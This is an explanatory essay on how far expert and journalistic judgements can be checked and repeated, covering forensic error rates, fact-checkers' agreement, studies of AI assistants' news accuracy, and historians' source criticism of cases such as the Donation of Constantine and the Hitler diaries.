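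A second judgement can be informative even when there is no complete rule for making it. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* describes a test in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The estimated rate of false matches was about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, and the estimated rate of missed matches was 2.9% for bullets and 1.9% for cartridge cases. A court that knows these rates can learn something from a second examiner's verdict, even if neither examiner can fully state the rule they used.

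A measured record can therefore partly substitute for a public rule, but it is only as reliable as the test that produced it. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* examines missing answers in such tests. If examiners skip the comparisons they would be most likely to get wrong, the measured error rate will be too low.

The second premise also requires too much independence. In the fingerprint study, examiners wrongly said that matching prints came from different fingers 8.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both make this mistake on 0.8% of matching pairs. But when one examiner had made it, another did so about 19% of the time, so both would make it on an estimated 1.7% of matching pairs, about double the rate under independence. The second examiner still avoided about four in five of the first examiner's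 mistakes. Agreement can be useful evidence without full independence, as it was for pairs of programs, provided that somebody has measured how often the judges err together.

Analysts who repeat a judgement can have a workplace or data in common, and this is easy to overlook when nobody has measured it. In the study of marital status and heart disease, the only two analysts who chose one particular model worked at the same institute. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) also points out that estimates from one dataset are not independent. Even if all 73 teams in the immigration study had agreed, a flaw in the survey could have misled them all.

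Training can make this worse, because students of the same teacher may converge on the teacher's mistakes. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that experts are right, so the important part of the reply is that they predict well. If a question has no correct answer, as may be true of which country is more democratic, agreement shows only that the judges share a standard. Knowing this still helps somebody predict what the next committee will decide.

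Feedback helps most when the right answer eventually becomes known. Fingerprint examiners can practise on prints from known fingers, but a social scientist who estimates the effect of immigration rarely learns the true effect. A conference reviewer may see a paper become famous years later, but that is at best indirect evidence that it deserved acceptance.

The evidence on expertise among data analysts is mixed. Aczel and colleagues found no clear relationship between analysts' ratings of their own statistical expertise and how often they reached the original conclusion, although most rated themselves highly. In the red-card study, by contrast, analysts whose peers had more confidence in them produced more similar results, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*. Better analysts may converge on the truth, or analysts may have more confidence in colleagues who use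 familiar methods. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true effect of skin colour in those data.

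## Checking news reports

A news report usually makes several claims, and some are far easier to check than others. Suppose a newspaper in the invented port of Velmora prints this:

An explosion destroyed a fuel depot on Tuesday afternoon and injured 14 people. The mayor said on Wednesday that the depot's owner had ignored two safety warnings. The owner's negligence caused the blast, which marks the end of the town's trust in heavy industry.

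| Claim | Ways to check it | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor made the statement | recording of the press conference | what an ambiguous phrase meant |
| An explosion destroyed the depot | photographs, satellite images, witnesses | whether "destroyed" fits a depot with one tank still standing |
| It injured 14 people | hospital lists | who counts as injured |
| The owner was responsible | inspection records, debris, staff accounts | how much care the owner should have taken |
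| The town no longer trusts heavy industry | surveys, interviews | what counts as trust, and whether the change will last |

A checker who confirms that the mayor said the owner ignored warnings has not confirmed that the owner ignored any. The newspaper could report the mayor's words accurately even if no inspector had ever sent a warning. Readers can easily miss this specification gap because a report of an accusation looks much like a report of a fact.

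The newspaper would have needed more evidence to write that the owner lied about the warnings. The American fact-checkers Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* and Louis Jacobson of PolitiFact generally avoid the word "lie" because it asserts intent, according to the National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality*. The same article lists hard numbers among the easiest things to check.

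### What records can settle

A complete and genuine recording settles which words a mayor used. A clip that starts a second late might leave out "The union claims that" and make the union's claim sound like the mayor's own. A checker therefore looks for the full recording and its provenance, the documented history of how it got from the camera to the viewer. A second recording from another camera also helps.

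Official filings need more care. An inspector's letter in a public register is good evidence that the inspector issued a warning on the date shown. A safety report that the owner filed shows only what the owner told the regulator, which may be false.

Satellite images can narrow down when something happened. If a depot is intact in Tuesday morning's image and burnt out in Wednesday morning's, it burned in between. The images don't show whether an explosion started the fire, and on a cloudy day they might not show the depot at all.

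### Locating and dating a photograph

Suppose somebody posts a photograph of smoke rising behind a lamp post and claims that it shows the depot on Tuesday. A checker can test the place and date in four steps:

1. Find the place. The checker compares the church tower, the cranes and the bend in the road with satellite images and street photographs. This search can take days, but once somebody has named the place, anyone can compare the landmarks in a few minutes. The match works like a certificate.
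2. Find the camera. If the tower appears directly behind the corner of a warehouse, the camera was somewhere on the straight line through both. Another pair of landmarks gives another line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross.
3. Measure a shadow. If the lamp post is 3 metres tall and its shadow on level ground is also 3 metres long, the sun was 45° above the horizon, because the tangent of 45° is 3/3 = 1.
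4. Compare the sun's position with its known path. The map shows that the shadow points due north, so the sun was due south and it was noon by the sun.

At noon in Velmora, which is 50° north of the equator,

height of the sun = 90° − latitude + declination

The *declination* is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead. Here it is 45° − 90° + 50° = 5°, which happens around 2 April and 10 September. In late June, the noon sun would be about 63° high and the shadow only 1.5 metres long, so if the explosion happened then, the photograph must show something else.

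In April or September, an error of 1° in the sun's noon height shifts the estimated date by two or three days. Around midsummer, that height changes so slowly that the same error can leave about five weeks of possible dates.

Anyone with the photograph and a map can repeat these steps without trusting the person who posted it. This is nearly a clean check, though its error rate depends on how sharp the photograph is and how carefully somebody measures it. The shadow doesn't reveal the year, because the sun follows almost the same path every year, but a new shop sign or a half-finished building might. Even a correct place and date doesn't show what caused the smoke, and a forger who knows the method can give a fake image the right shadows.

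### Witnesses and the two-source rule

When there is no record, a reporter depends on testimony, which is what a person or document reports about an event. Suppose a dock worker says that a fire broke out at the depot and then set off an explosion. Her account is good evidence if it meets four conditions:

- Access: she could see the depot from where she stood.
- Competence: she can tell what she saw from what she inferred. Sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so an honest witness who sees a flash and then hears a bang may wrongly conclude that the fire came first.
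- Honesty: she is trying to tell the truth, even if she works for the depot's owner or for a rival.
- Independence: she is reporting what she saw, and not what a colleague told her afterwards.

Many newsrooms follow a *two-source rule*: a reporter must have two people confirm a sensitive claim before publishing it. The rule protects against one person's mistake or lie, but it fails if both people got the claim from the same source. For example, a fire officer and the mayor's assistant might each confirm that a valve had failed, but if both had read the same message from the depot's manager, the reporter would have only the manager's word for it.

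In *circular reporting*, a claim appears to be confirmed by a source that copied it. In February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous editor added "Wilhelm" to his many first names on German Wikipedia. The newspaper *Bild* and the news site Spiegel Online were among those that repeated the invented name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for evidence, someone cited the Spiegel Online article. The anonymous editor later explained the hoax on BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press. A checker who counted publications would have become more confident as the mistake spread, but the minister's birth certificate would have exposed it.

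Copying also spreads honest mistakes. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, describes an answer in which ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". A journalist at Radio-Canada found that Trudeau had called the tariffs a very stupid thing to do. Several news outlets had printed the altered version, and the journalist thought ChatGPT had probably taken it from them.

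Reporters can check a claim by asking each source how they know it and tracing the answers back to a record or to somebody who was there. This can be difficult when sources want to stay anonymous, because readers, and sometimes other reporters, can't tell whether two anonymous sources are the same person.

### Why early reports change

On Tuesday evening, one Velmora hospital lists nine injured people and another lists eight, so the first reports give a total of 17. By Thursday, reporters have learned that three patients moved between the hospitals and are on both lists, so the total drops to 14. It may rise again when people who went home coughing see a doctor, or fall if the authorities decide to count only those who stayed overnight. The double counting was a mistake, but these later changes would come from new information or a new definition.

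Early figures may also be forecasts. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. The EBU and BBC found that the AI assistant Perplexity later gave this range with only the caveat that nobody had officially confirmed it. Its answer left out that the range was an estimate from the immediate aftermath, not a count of the dead.

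A checker needs to know the date of a claim as well as its content. "Francis is the Pope" was true in March 2025 and false in May, when several AI assistants were still asserting it.

If a news report says that an explosion on Tuesday hurt 14 people, nobody can repeat the explosion to check. Investigators can re-run a calculation on the footage, or heat a valve like the one at the site until it leaks, but these tests only show how the explosion could have happened. The evidence also gets worse as the fire brigade moves the debris, a shop's security camera records over Tuesday's footage, and witnesses hear one another's stories. A reporter who arrives a year later therefore has less to work with, whereas someone who checks a calculation a year later still has the same inputs.

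### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checking organisations investigate public claims and often rate them on a scale from true to false. Comparing two organisations' verdicts on the same claim can show how repeatable this work is.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact's ratings of statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election with those of *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Both organisations rated only one in ten of the statements. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but less in the ambiguous middle of the scale. A hostile commentary, *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, gives the sample as 1,178 PolitiFact ratings and 325 from the *Post*, with 77 statements in common. These counts fit "one in ten" only if each shared statement is counted twice, once for each organisation. By the same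 counts, PolitiFact also rated almost a quarter of the statements the *Post* rated.

The abstract of Lim's 2017 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reproduces, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and calls this much too low for social science. *Kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

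It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from a larger sample. They collected 11,639 articles by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact, published between 2016 and 2022, and used software to find claims with similar wording. They found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact, and the ratings were identical for 521 of them (69.6%). They then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

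- In 98 cases, Snopes had a more specific label, such as "Miscaptioned" or "Satire".
- In 59, the two focused on different aspects. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise in 2022, but PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False" instead of "False" because their office budgets had risen.
- In 57, the claims were not really the same. One was that five people had died in the Capitol riot, and the other that only one had.
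- In 13, Snopes rated a claim "Unproven" and PolitiFact rated it "False", which Lee and colleagues put down to timing.
- In one, the verdicts contradicted each other.

The only contradiction was about whether Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. He had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated the claim "Mostly False". Both had his exact words, so even checking a claim about what somebody said can depend on interpretation.

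One contradiction in 749 is a generous summary of how well the two organisations agreed. Deciding which aspect of a claim matters most is part of a fact-checker's judgement, so differences of focus arguably count as disagreements. If we count them and exclude the 57 mismatched pairs, the two organisations disagreed on 60 of 692 claims, or about 9%. Lee and colleagues also read only the pairs with different ratings, so the 521 agreements could include pairs of different false claims about the same subject.

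The verdicts were also not always independent. PolitiFact cited Snopes when it checked whether the rapper DMX had received a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the *Post* and PolitiFact handled statements by Donald Trump during his first presidency, treating which statements they chose separately from how they rated them. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was false or misleading.

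### The dispute over fact-checking

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat politics as if its facts were unambiguous. They objected that fact-checkers choose claims without a sampling rule, so a politician's tally of false ratings doesn't show how often that politician is wrong. They also objected to rating predictions and causal claims as settled facts, and to giving one rating to a statement that contains several claims. The Velmora report, for example, might give the right number of injured but the wrong cause, and a reader who saw only the rating "Half True" would not know which part was wrong.

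Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from anecdotes, some from outlets that did not check facts regularly. She also offered evidence that established fact-checkers reach consistent verdicts. She wrote that fact-checking is useful as long as politicians make plainly deceptive claims. Uscinski answered that shared political bias could produce consistent verdicts as easily as shared access to the truth could.

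Both sides can find support in the later figures, partly because the studies measure agreement differently. Suppose two organisations would agree on 37.5% of claims by chance, which is plausible when most of the claims they check turn out to be false. If they actually agree on 70%, then

kappa = (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.52

Lim's low kappa and Lee and colleagues' 69.6% could therefore describe much the same level of agreement.

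How often fact-checkers agree also depends on the mix of claims they check. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Morgan Marietta and others, in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Amazeen's defence works well for claims like the one about a pay rise, which payroll records can refute, but Uscinski and Butler's criticism is stronger for claims about how the national debt will affect the economy. I think Uscinski and Butler were right about single ratings for mixed statements, but that is a reason to rate the parts separately, not to stop checking. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, concedes that assigning a rating is an editorial method, not a scientific one.

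Uscinski's point about bias is harder to answer, because these studies measure only agreement and do not compare the verdicts with facts that later became certain.

### How AI assistants answer questions about the news

More people now get news from AI assistants. For one of the largest studies of the answers these assistants give, the EBU and BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, and told them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The questions came from real searches, and the organisers did not choose them to be difficult. At the broadcasters, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

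A "significant issue" was one serious enough, for example, to mislead a reader materially:

| Significant issue | All answers | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26–67% |
| Sources missing or not supporting the claim | 31% | 14–51% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% | 8–40% |
| Too little context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, so it doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing, but its rate of accuracy problems was close to the other assistants'.

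Not counting problems with sources, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. This fits the difference between a fixed fact and a judgement. But the rate was 47% for answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, even though the answer is a number. Assistants can struggle with a factual question if the answer keeps changing.

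Quotations are among the easiest things to check, because anyone can search the source for the words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with one. Missing context takes more work to spot. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024, or about 11%. In the source, 219 is the number of events recorded. The researchers had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

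The journalists' ratings are also judgements. EBU and BBC gave the journalists definitions and worked examples, and each broadcaster then rechecked every significant issue its journalists had reported. This would catch false alarms, but not most of the errors that the journalists had missed. EBU and BBC give no figure for how often two journalists would give the same answer the same rating. They acknowledge that some of the gap between 26% and 67% is probably due to differences in strictness, in language and in how much material each broadcaster has online. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they are asking AI companies for more control over how assistants use their work. This doesn't justify dismissing the examples, many of which readers can check against the source, but it matters more for ratings of tone and context.

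Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, which an assistant produces in seconds. Few readers will do the same.

The models in the study are now old; ChatGPT was running GPT-4o. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in the new study, although the questions had changed. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

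The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published a newer test in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were generally right and resisted well-established falsehoods, but some answers changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

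One of Gemini's mistakes shows why checking the arithmetic is not enough. Full Fact asked it how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini took the total of 14,526 and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the answer wrongly included that day. To find the error, a checker had to look up which dates the official figures covered.

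Most of these questions have an official answer, which makes Full Fact's marking easier to repeat than the broadcasters' ratings. For the same reason, the test covers less of what people want from the news. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can make conspiracy theories look legitimate.

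## Checking claims about the past

Historians ask many of the same questions as reporters, but usually after the witnesses have died and most of the documents have been lost. Some of their claims are still as well established as anything in a newspaper, but historians have disagreed about others for generations.

### Five claims about 1914

The outbreak of the First World War gives rise to claims of at least five kinds:

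| Kind | Example | Evidence | Do historians agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914 | the telegram, newspapers in many countries | yes |
| Event | Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo | witnesses, trial records | yes |
| Cause | German support for Austria-Hungary turned a Balkan quarrel into a European war | diplomatic papers, military orders | partly |
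| Counterfactual | Without the murder, there would have been no general war in 1914 | earlier crises, war plans | no |
| Importance | The war was the most important event of the twentieth century | everything that followed | no |

The date of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia, 28 July 1914, is about as safe as a historical claim can be, because a forger would have had to alter newspapers in libraries all over the world. A checker only needs to know which calendar a document uses. Serbia's calendar was thirteen days behind, so 28 July was 15 July in Belgrade.

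Historians also agree on most of what governments did next. Germany promised on 5 and 6 July to back Austria-Hungary, Russia ordered a general mobilisation of its army on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Historians disagree about how much each decision contributed to the war. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer placed most of the responsibility on Germany's leaders, whereas Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads it across several governments. Fischer and Clark accept the same dates but differ over what the leaders intended and how to weigh one government's risks against another's, and confirming the text of a telegram wouldn't settle those questions.

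Claims about importance are even harder to check because people can disagree about the standard, as they do in the disputes over democracy and art. Someone who ranks events by deaths may choose the Second World War as the most important, while someone who ranks them by how much they led to may choose the First.

### Questions to ask of a document

*Source criticism* is the practice of working out what a document can be evidence for. One useful example is the Yellow Book, a collection of diplomatic papers that the French government published in late 1914 to justify its conduct. It includes a telegram of 31 July from the French ambassador in St Petersburg, reporting that Russia had ordered a general mobilisation. A historian can ask five questions about it:

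1. Is it genuine? The Yellow Book is, but the telegram in it is not the one the ambassador sent. His original was a single short statement that Russia had given the order. The printed version adds that Russia was responding to Austria-Hungary's general mobilisation and to secret German preparations.
2. Who wrote it? The ambassador wrote the report of the order, but officials in Paris were responsible for the explanation.
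3. What could the author know? An ambassador in the Russian capital could easily learn of the order, but he was badly placed to know about secret preparations in Germany.
4. What did the author want? The French government wanted its ally's mobilisation to look defensive. In fact Austria-Hungary ordered its general mobilisation on 31 July, the day after Russia.
5. Which sources copy which? A newspaper that reprinted the telegram adds nothing to it, and neither does a memoir whose author had read the newspaper.

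An altered document can still be good evidence of something else. The printed telegram is no use as evidence of why Russia mobilised, but it shows fairly clearly what the French government wanted people to believe.

### Independent testimonies and a common cause

Once a historian knows who copied whom, the remaining testimonies can support one another. Tucker (2025), in *Historiographic Reasoning*, distinguishes between transmitting knowledge and generating it. One truthful witness transmits what she already knew. Several independent witnesses can let a historian generate knowledge, because together they make a conclusion more probable than any of them does alone. Canals Riera (2026), in *Aviezer Tucker, Historiographic Reasoning*, a review of the book, sets out three stages:

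1. Decide whether the testimonies are more likely to have a common origin or separate ones.
2. If they probably have a common origin, work out the channels through which information travelled from it to each testimony.
3. Use the testimonies together to infer what the origin was like.

The second stage matters because the common origin may be an earlier text and not the event itself.

Tucker describes the reasoning with Bayes' rule, which for this purpose says

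odds after the testimony = odds before × (chance of the testimony if the event happened ÷ chance of it if the event did not happen)

Suppose two memoirs of July 1914 mention that a minister spilled ink on the declaration of war. Before reading them, we might give such an odd detail a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a writer would mention it 20% of the time if it happened, and would invent it 0.1% of the time if it didn't. Each independent memoir then multiplies the odds by 200. One memoir raises the probability to about 2%, and two raise it to about 80%. But if the second writer took the story from the first, the probability stays at about 2%.

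Historians don't calculate like this, and Tucker doesn't say that they do. According to a review of his earlier book, *Our Knowledge of the Past*, it can be enough to judge roughly how much more probable a common cause is than separate causes. Tucker's own example is the hypothesis that Polynesians and Americans were in contact by sea before Europeans arrived. It is improbable at first, but becomes much more probable once archaeologists find that Polynesians were already growing sweet potatoes, an American crop.

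Canals Riera finds the approach promising but complains that Tucker passes over the open disputes about Bayesian reasoning, including where the starting probability comes from. A historian who initially puts the odds of the spilled ink at one in a million will be only about 4% confident in it after reading both memoirs. Better evidence would eventually lead the two historians to agree, but they may never find it. Tucker's account seems most useful for explaining why independence matters, and less useful for deciding how confident to be.

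### The Donation of Constantine

In the document known as the Donation of Constantine, the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337, gives the pope authority over Rome and the western half of the empire. Medieval popes used it in disputes with secular rulers. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued, largely from its language, that it was a forgery:

- The emperor consults his "satraps". This was a title for Persian governors, and Romans of Constantine's time did not use it for their own officials.
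- The writer describes the emperor's diadem as gold set with jewels, but in that period a diadem was a band of cloth.
- Constantinople appears in a list of the leading churches, although elsewhere in the same document the emperor is still planning to build the city.

Valla worked for Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting for the kingdom of Naples against a rival whom the pope supported, so he was not a neutral critic. But readers don't have to take his word, because anybody who knows Latin can look for "satraps" in texts of the period. The check also doesn't require knowing who forged the document or why.

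This check depends on the other texts being reliably dated. A single word from a later period could also have come from a copyist trying to improve a genuine original. That explanation becomes less plausible with each further mistake, and it does not easily account for a document that contradicts itself about whether a city exists.

Counting copies would not have helped Valla, because the versions in collections of church law came from one text. An earlier argument by the churchman Nicholas of Cusa was more useful. In 1433 he pointed out that he could find no mention of the gift in the early histories. Silence is weaker evidence than an anachronism, since histories get lost, but the two arguments would be wrong for different reasons.

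Neither argument shows that Constantine gave the pope nothing. Valla argued for that separately, by pointing out that emperors had gone on governing the West after the supposed gift.

### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's diaries. A forger named Konrad Kujau had written them. Henke, in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, describes the events from the position of the archivist responsible for Nazi party records at West Germany's Federal Archives:

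- April 1982: Two *Stern* journalists showed Henke some loose sheets that seemed to be in Hitler's handwriting. They did not mention diaries.
- May 1982: A state police office compared four documents with Hitler autographs from the Archives and concluded that the handwriting seemed to be his. Henke later heard that an American and a Swiss expert had reached the same conclusion.
- 6 July 1982: Nine of the supposed originals went to the federal police for tests of the paper and ink.
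- 28 March 1983: The federal police expert told Henke that at least one sheet might contain a whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime. He wanted to consult a paper chemist before deciding.
- 22 April: *Stern* announced the diaries anyway. This was the first that the Archives had heard of them.
- 25 April: *Stern* let Henke choose three volumes to take away for examination.
- 30 April: Henke and a colleague began checking the contents, working separately so that neither would influence the other.
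- 6 May: The Archives announced that the diaries were forgeries. Two federal laboratories had found that the paper, binding and ink did not date from the 1930s or early 1940s.

Some of the handwriting experts checked the diaries against forged samples. DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* reports that Kujau, who forged the diaries, had also written some of the samples. Dummies' *Forensics Case Faking Hitlers Diaries* says the same of the samples given to the Swiss expert, Max Frei-Sulzer, and the American, Ordway Hilton. Both concluded that one person had written everything, which may well have been correct, but they wrongly thought that person was Hitler. A third expert comparing the same papers would probably have made the same mistake.

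The bad samples may not explain every verdict. By Henke's account, the state police had genuine autographs from the Archives and still got it wrong. But according to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*, one expert, the autograph dealer Charles Hamilton, looked at photocopies of a few extracts and rejected them as too smooth and consistent.

The Christian Science Monitor's *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries* (1983) reported the Archives' president as saying that only one of eight documents his office had pronounced genuine seemed to come from the diaries. There was therefore also a specification gap, because a verdict on loose sheets was being treated as a verdict on sixty volumes.

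The material tests did not depend on anyone's judgment of handwriting. Dummies reports that the paper contained a whitener that did not exist until 1954 and that the bindings contained polyester. *The Pursuit of Fakery*, an article about the documents expert Kenneth Rendell, describes how such whiteners make paper glow under ultraviolet light, after which chemists can confirm their presence. A diary entry written in 1934 cannot be on paper made in the 1950s. Passing the test would not have proved the diaries genuine, though, because a forger who had found old notebooks would also have passed.

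Henke had in any case found enough evidence of forgery in the text. An entry for June 1934 gave the justice minister a title that did not come into official use until October, an anachronism like Valla's satraps. Much of the content came from a Nazi newspaper and from a post-war collection of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus, who had relied on newspapers. The diaries repeated many of the newspapers' errors and left out secret events that the newspapers had missed. Kujau also misread his sources. On 16 August 1937 Hitler sent a general a telegram congratulating him on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. Kujau reversed this and had the general congratulate Hitler, who was 48 and so could not have joined the army fifty years earlier.

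Some interior ministry officials still did not think the textual evidence was sufficient, so the Archives had to ask for four more volumes. Henke thought that any historian who knew the period could have exposed the diaries, and that *Stern*'s managers had kept the magazine's own historians out.

### Why a few traces can be enough

The past is hard to forge because real events leave many traces. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, bases an argument on this, using what the philosopher David Lewis called the "asymmetry of overdetermination". When a baseball breaks a window, glass scatters across the room. An investigator can infer what happened from some of the pieces, so a culprit who sweeps up half of them has not destroyed the evidence. Removing every trace of the breakage is much harder than preventing it would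 have been.

Cleland concludes that research on past events is not inferior to laboratory science, even though nobody can run the past again. Experimenters repeat a test under varied conditions, while historical scientists propose several explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains much better than the others. For example, scientists had proposed that the dinosaurs were killed off by disease, climate change, volcanoes or an asteroid. In 1980 researchers reported that a thin layer of rock from that time contained about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium, some thirty times the usual level. This left volcanoes and an asteroid as the plausible sources. Researchers then found quartz in the same layer, damaged in a way seen at asteroid craters and nuclear test sites but not at volcanoes. This settled the question in favor of an asteroid for most geologists,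 even before anyone had found the crater.

Cleland argues that there are usually many ways to establish that an event happened. She accepts that traces decay, and that some events may leave none that anyone could ever find.

Human history is also harder to check because its traces survive selectively. Governments and families can destroy papers as well as keep them, and other papers are lost by chance. In April 1945 a British air raid on Potsdam destroyed most of the Prussian army's archive, including records that would have helped historians of 1914. The surviving papers are not a random sample of what people wrote, so ten documents that support a claim are weaker evidence if its opponents' papers were destroyed.

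How much this matters depends on how detailed the claim is. *Overdetermination, underdetermination, and epistemic granularity in the historical sciences* (Malaterre, 2024) makes this point in general terms. Nobody could remove the evidence that a war began in the summer of 1914. But historians depend on a few people's accounts for the exact words with which Russia's foreign minister persuaded the tsar to mobilise. Cleland's argument works very well for the first claim and may fail for the second, although both concern the same week.

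### Causes and what would have happened otherwise

Evidence that an event happened may not show what it caused. Many palaeontologists accepted that an asteroid had hit the Earth but not that it had killed the dinosaurs. The fossil record was too coarse to distinguish extinctions within a few years from extinctions spread over as much as 500,000 years. Cleland reports that they changed their minds after detailed work on ammonites, a group of shellfish with a much fuller fossil record, indicated that the extinctions were rapid and worldwide.

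Causes in political history are harder to establish. To say that the murder of Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War usually implies a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Here, the claim is that the war would not have come when it did if Princip had missed. Historians cannot check this directly against archives, because there are no records of events that did not happen.

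Evidence about whether war would have broken out in 1914 without the murder of Franz Ferdinand has to be indirect. Austria-Hungary came close to fighting Serbia during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 but held back, and Franz Ferdinand was among those who argued for peace. This suggests that the murder made a difference. But the alliances and war plans would still have existed without it, and another crisis might have led to war. Historians can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether war would have come that year. They should be even less sure about what Europe would have looked like in 1920, because each further step adds doubt. Someone who is 80% confident of each of four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident of the whole chain.

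General theories offer historians limited help. According to Canals Riera, Tucker thinks that historians who use them face a dilemma. Many wars can support a theory such as "rival alliances make wars more likely", but it is too imprecise to explain the First World War. If a historian adjusts the theory to fit the events of July 1914, the other wars no longer support it.

Tucker also denies that historians need counterfactuals to identify causes, though he accepts that they may need counterfactuals to say whether an outcome was necessary or could easily have been different. Canals Riera objects that Tucker doesn't explain how these two tasks differ. Many philosophers of history treat a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the effect, even if some other set could have produced it too. For instance, a short circuit may burn down a house only because something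 flammable is nearby and there are no sprinklers, but those conditions would not start the fire without the short circuit.

An example that Cleland uses for another purpose gives Tucker some support. If several bullets from a firing squad hit a man's heart at once, he would still have died if any one of them had missed. By the simple test, "Would it have happened otherwise?", no bullet caused his death. So a cause need not make a difference to whether its effect happens. But historians of 1914 usually want to know which decisions did make a difference, so they have to consider what would have happened without those decisions.

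### What economic historians agree on

Surveys can show where agreement stops. Whaples (1995), in *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians*, put forty propositions to 178 randomly chosen members of the Economic History Association, roughly half of them economists and half historians. They could generally agree, agree with provisos or generally disagree. The table gives the share who generally disagreed, so figures near 50% mean that the group was split:

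| Proposition | Economists | Historians |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery was economically moribund just before the American Civil War | 98% | 95% |
| Colonists' debts were among the most powerful causes of the American Revolution | 92% | 74% |
| Without railways, the American economy would have grown very little in the nineteenth century | 89% | 66% |
| The economic burden of British policies was the spark to the Revolution | 53% | 58% |
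| Monetary forces were the primary cause of the Great Depression | 52% | 66% |
| New Deal policies lengthened and deepened the Depression | 51% | 74% |
| After the Civil War, economic competition among whites did much to protect black southerners from racial coercion | 34% | 78% |

The answers about the American Revolution follow a similar pattern to those about 1914. Most respondents rejected debts as a leading cause, and nearly nine in ten agreed, fully or with provisos, that Britain's trade restrictions had cost the colonists little. But they were divided over whether the economic burden of British policies had sparked the Revolution.

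The two groups agreed on some counterfactual claims. Most of both groups rejected the one about railways. Whaples credits the economist Robert Fogel, who had estimated the railways' "social savings", meaning how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by other means. His estimates were controversial, but they gave critics specific numbers to attack. About three-quarters of each group also accepted, mostly with provisos, that better decisions by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would have made the Depression less severe.

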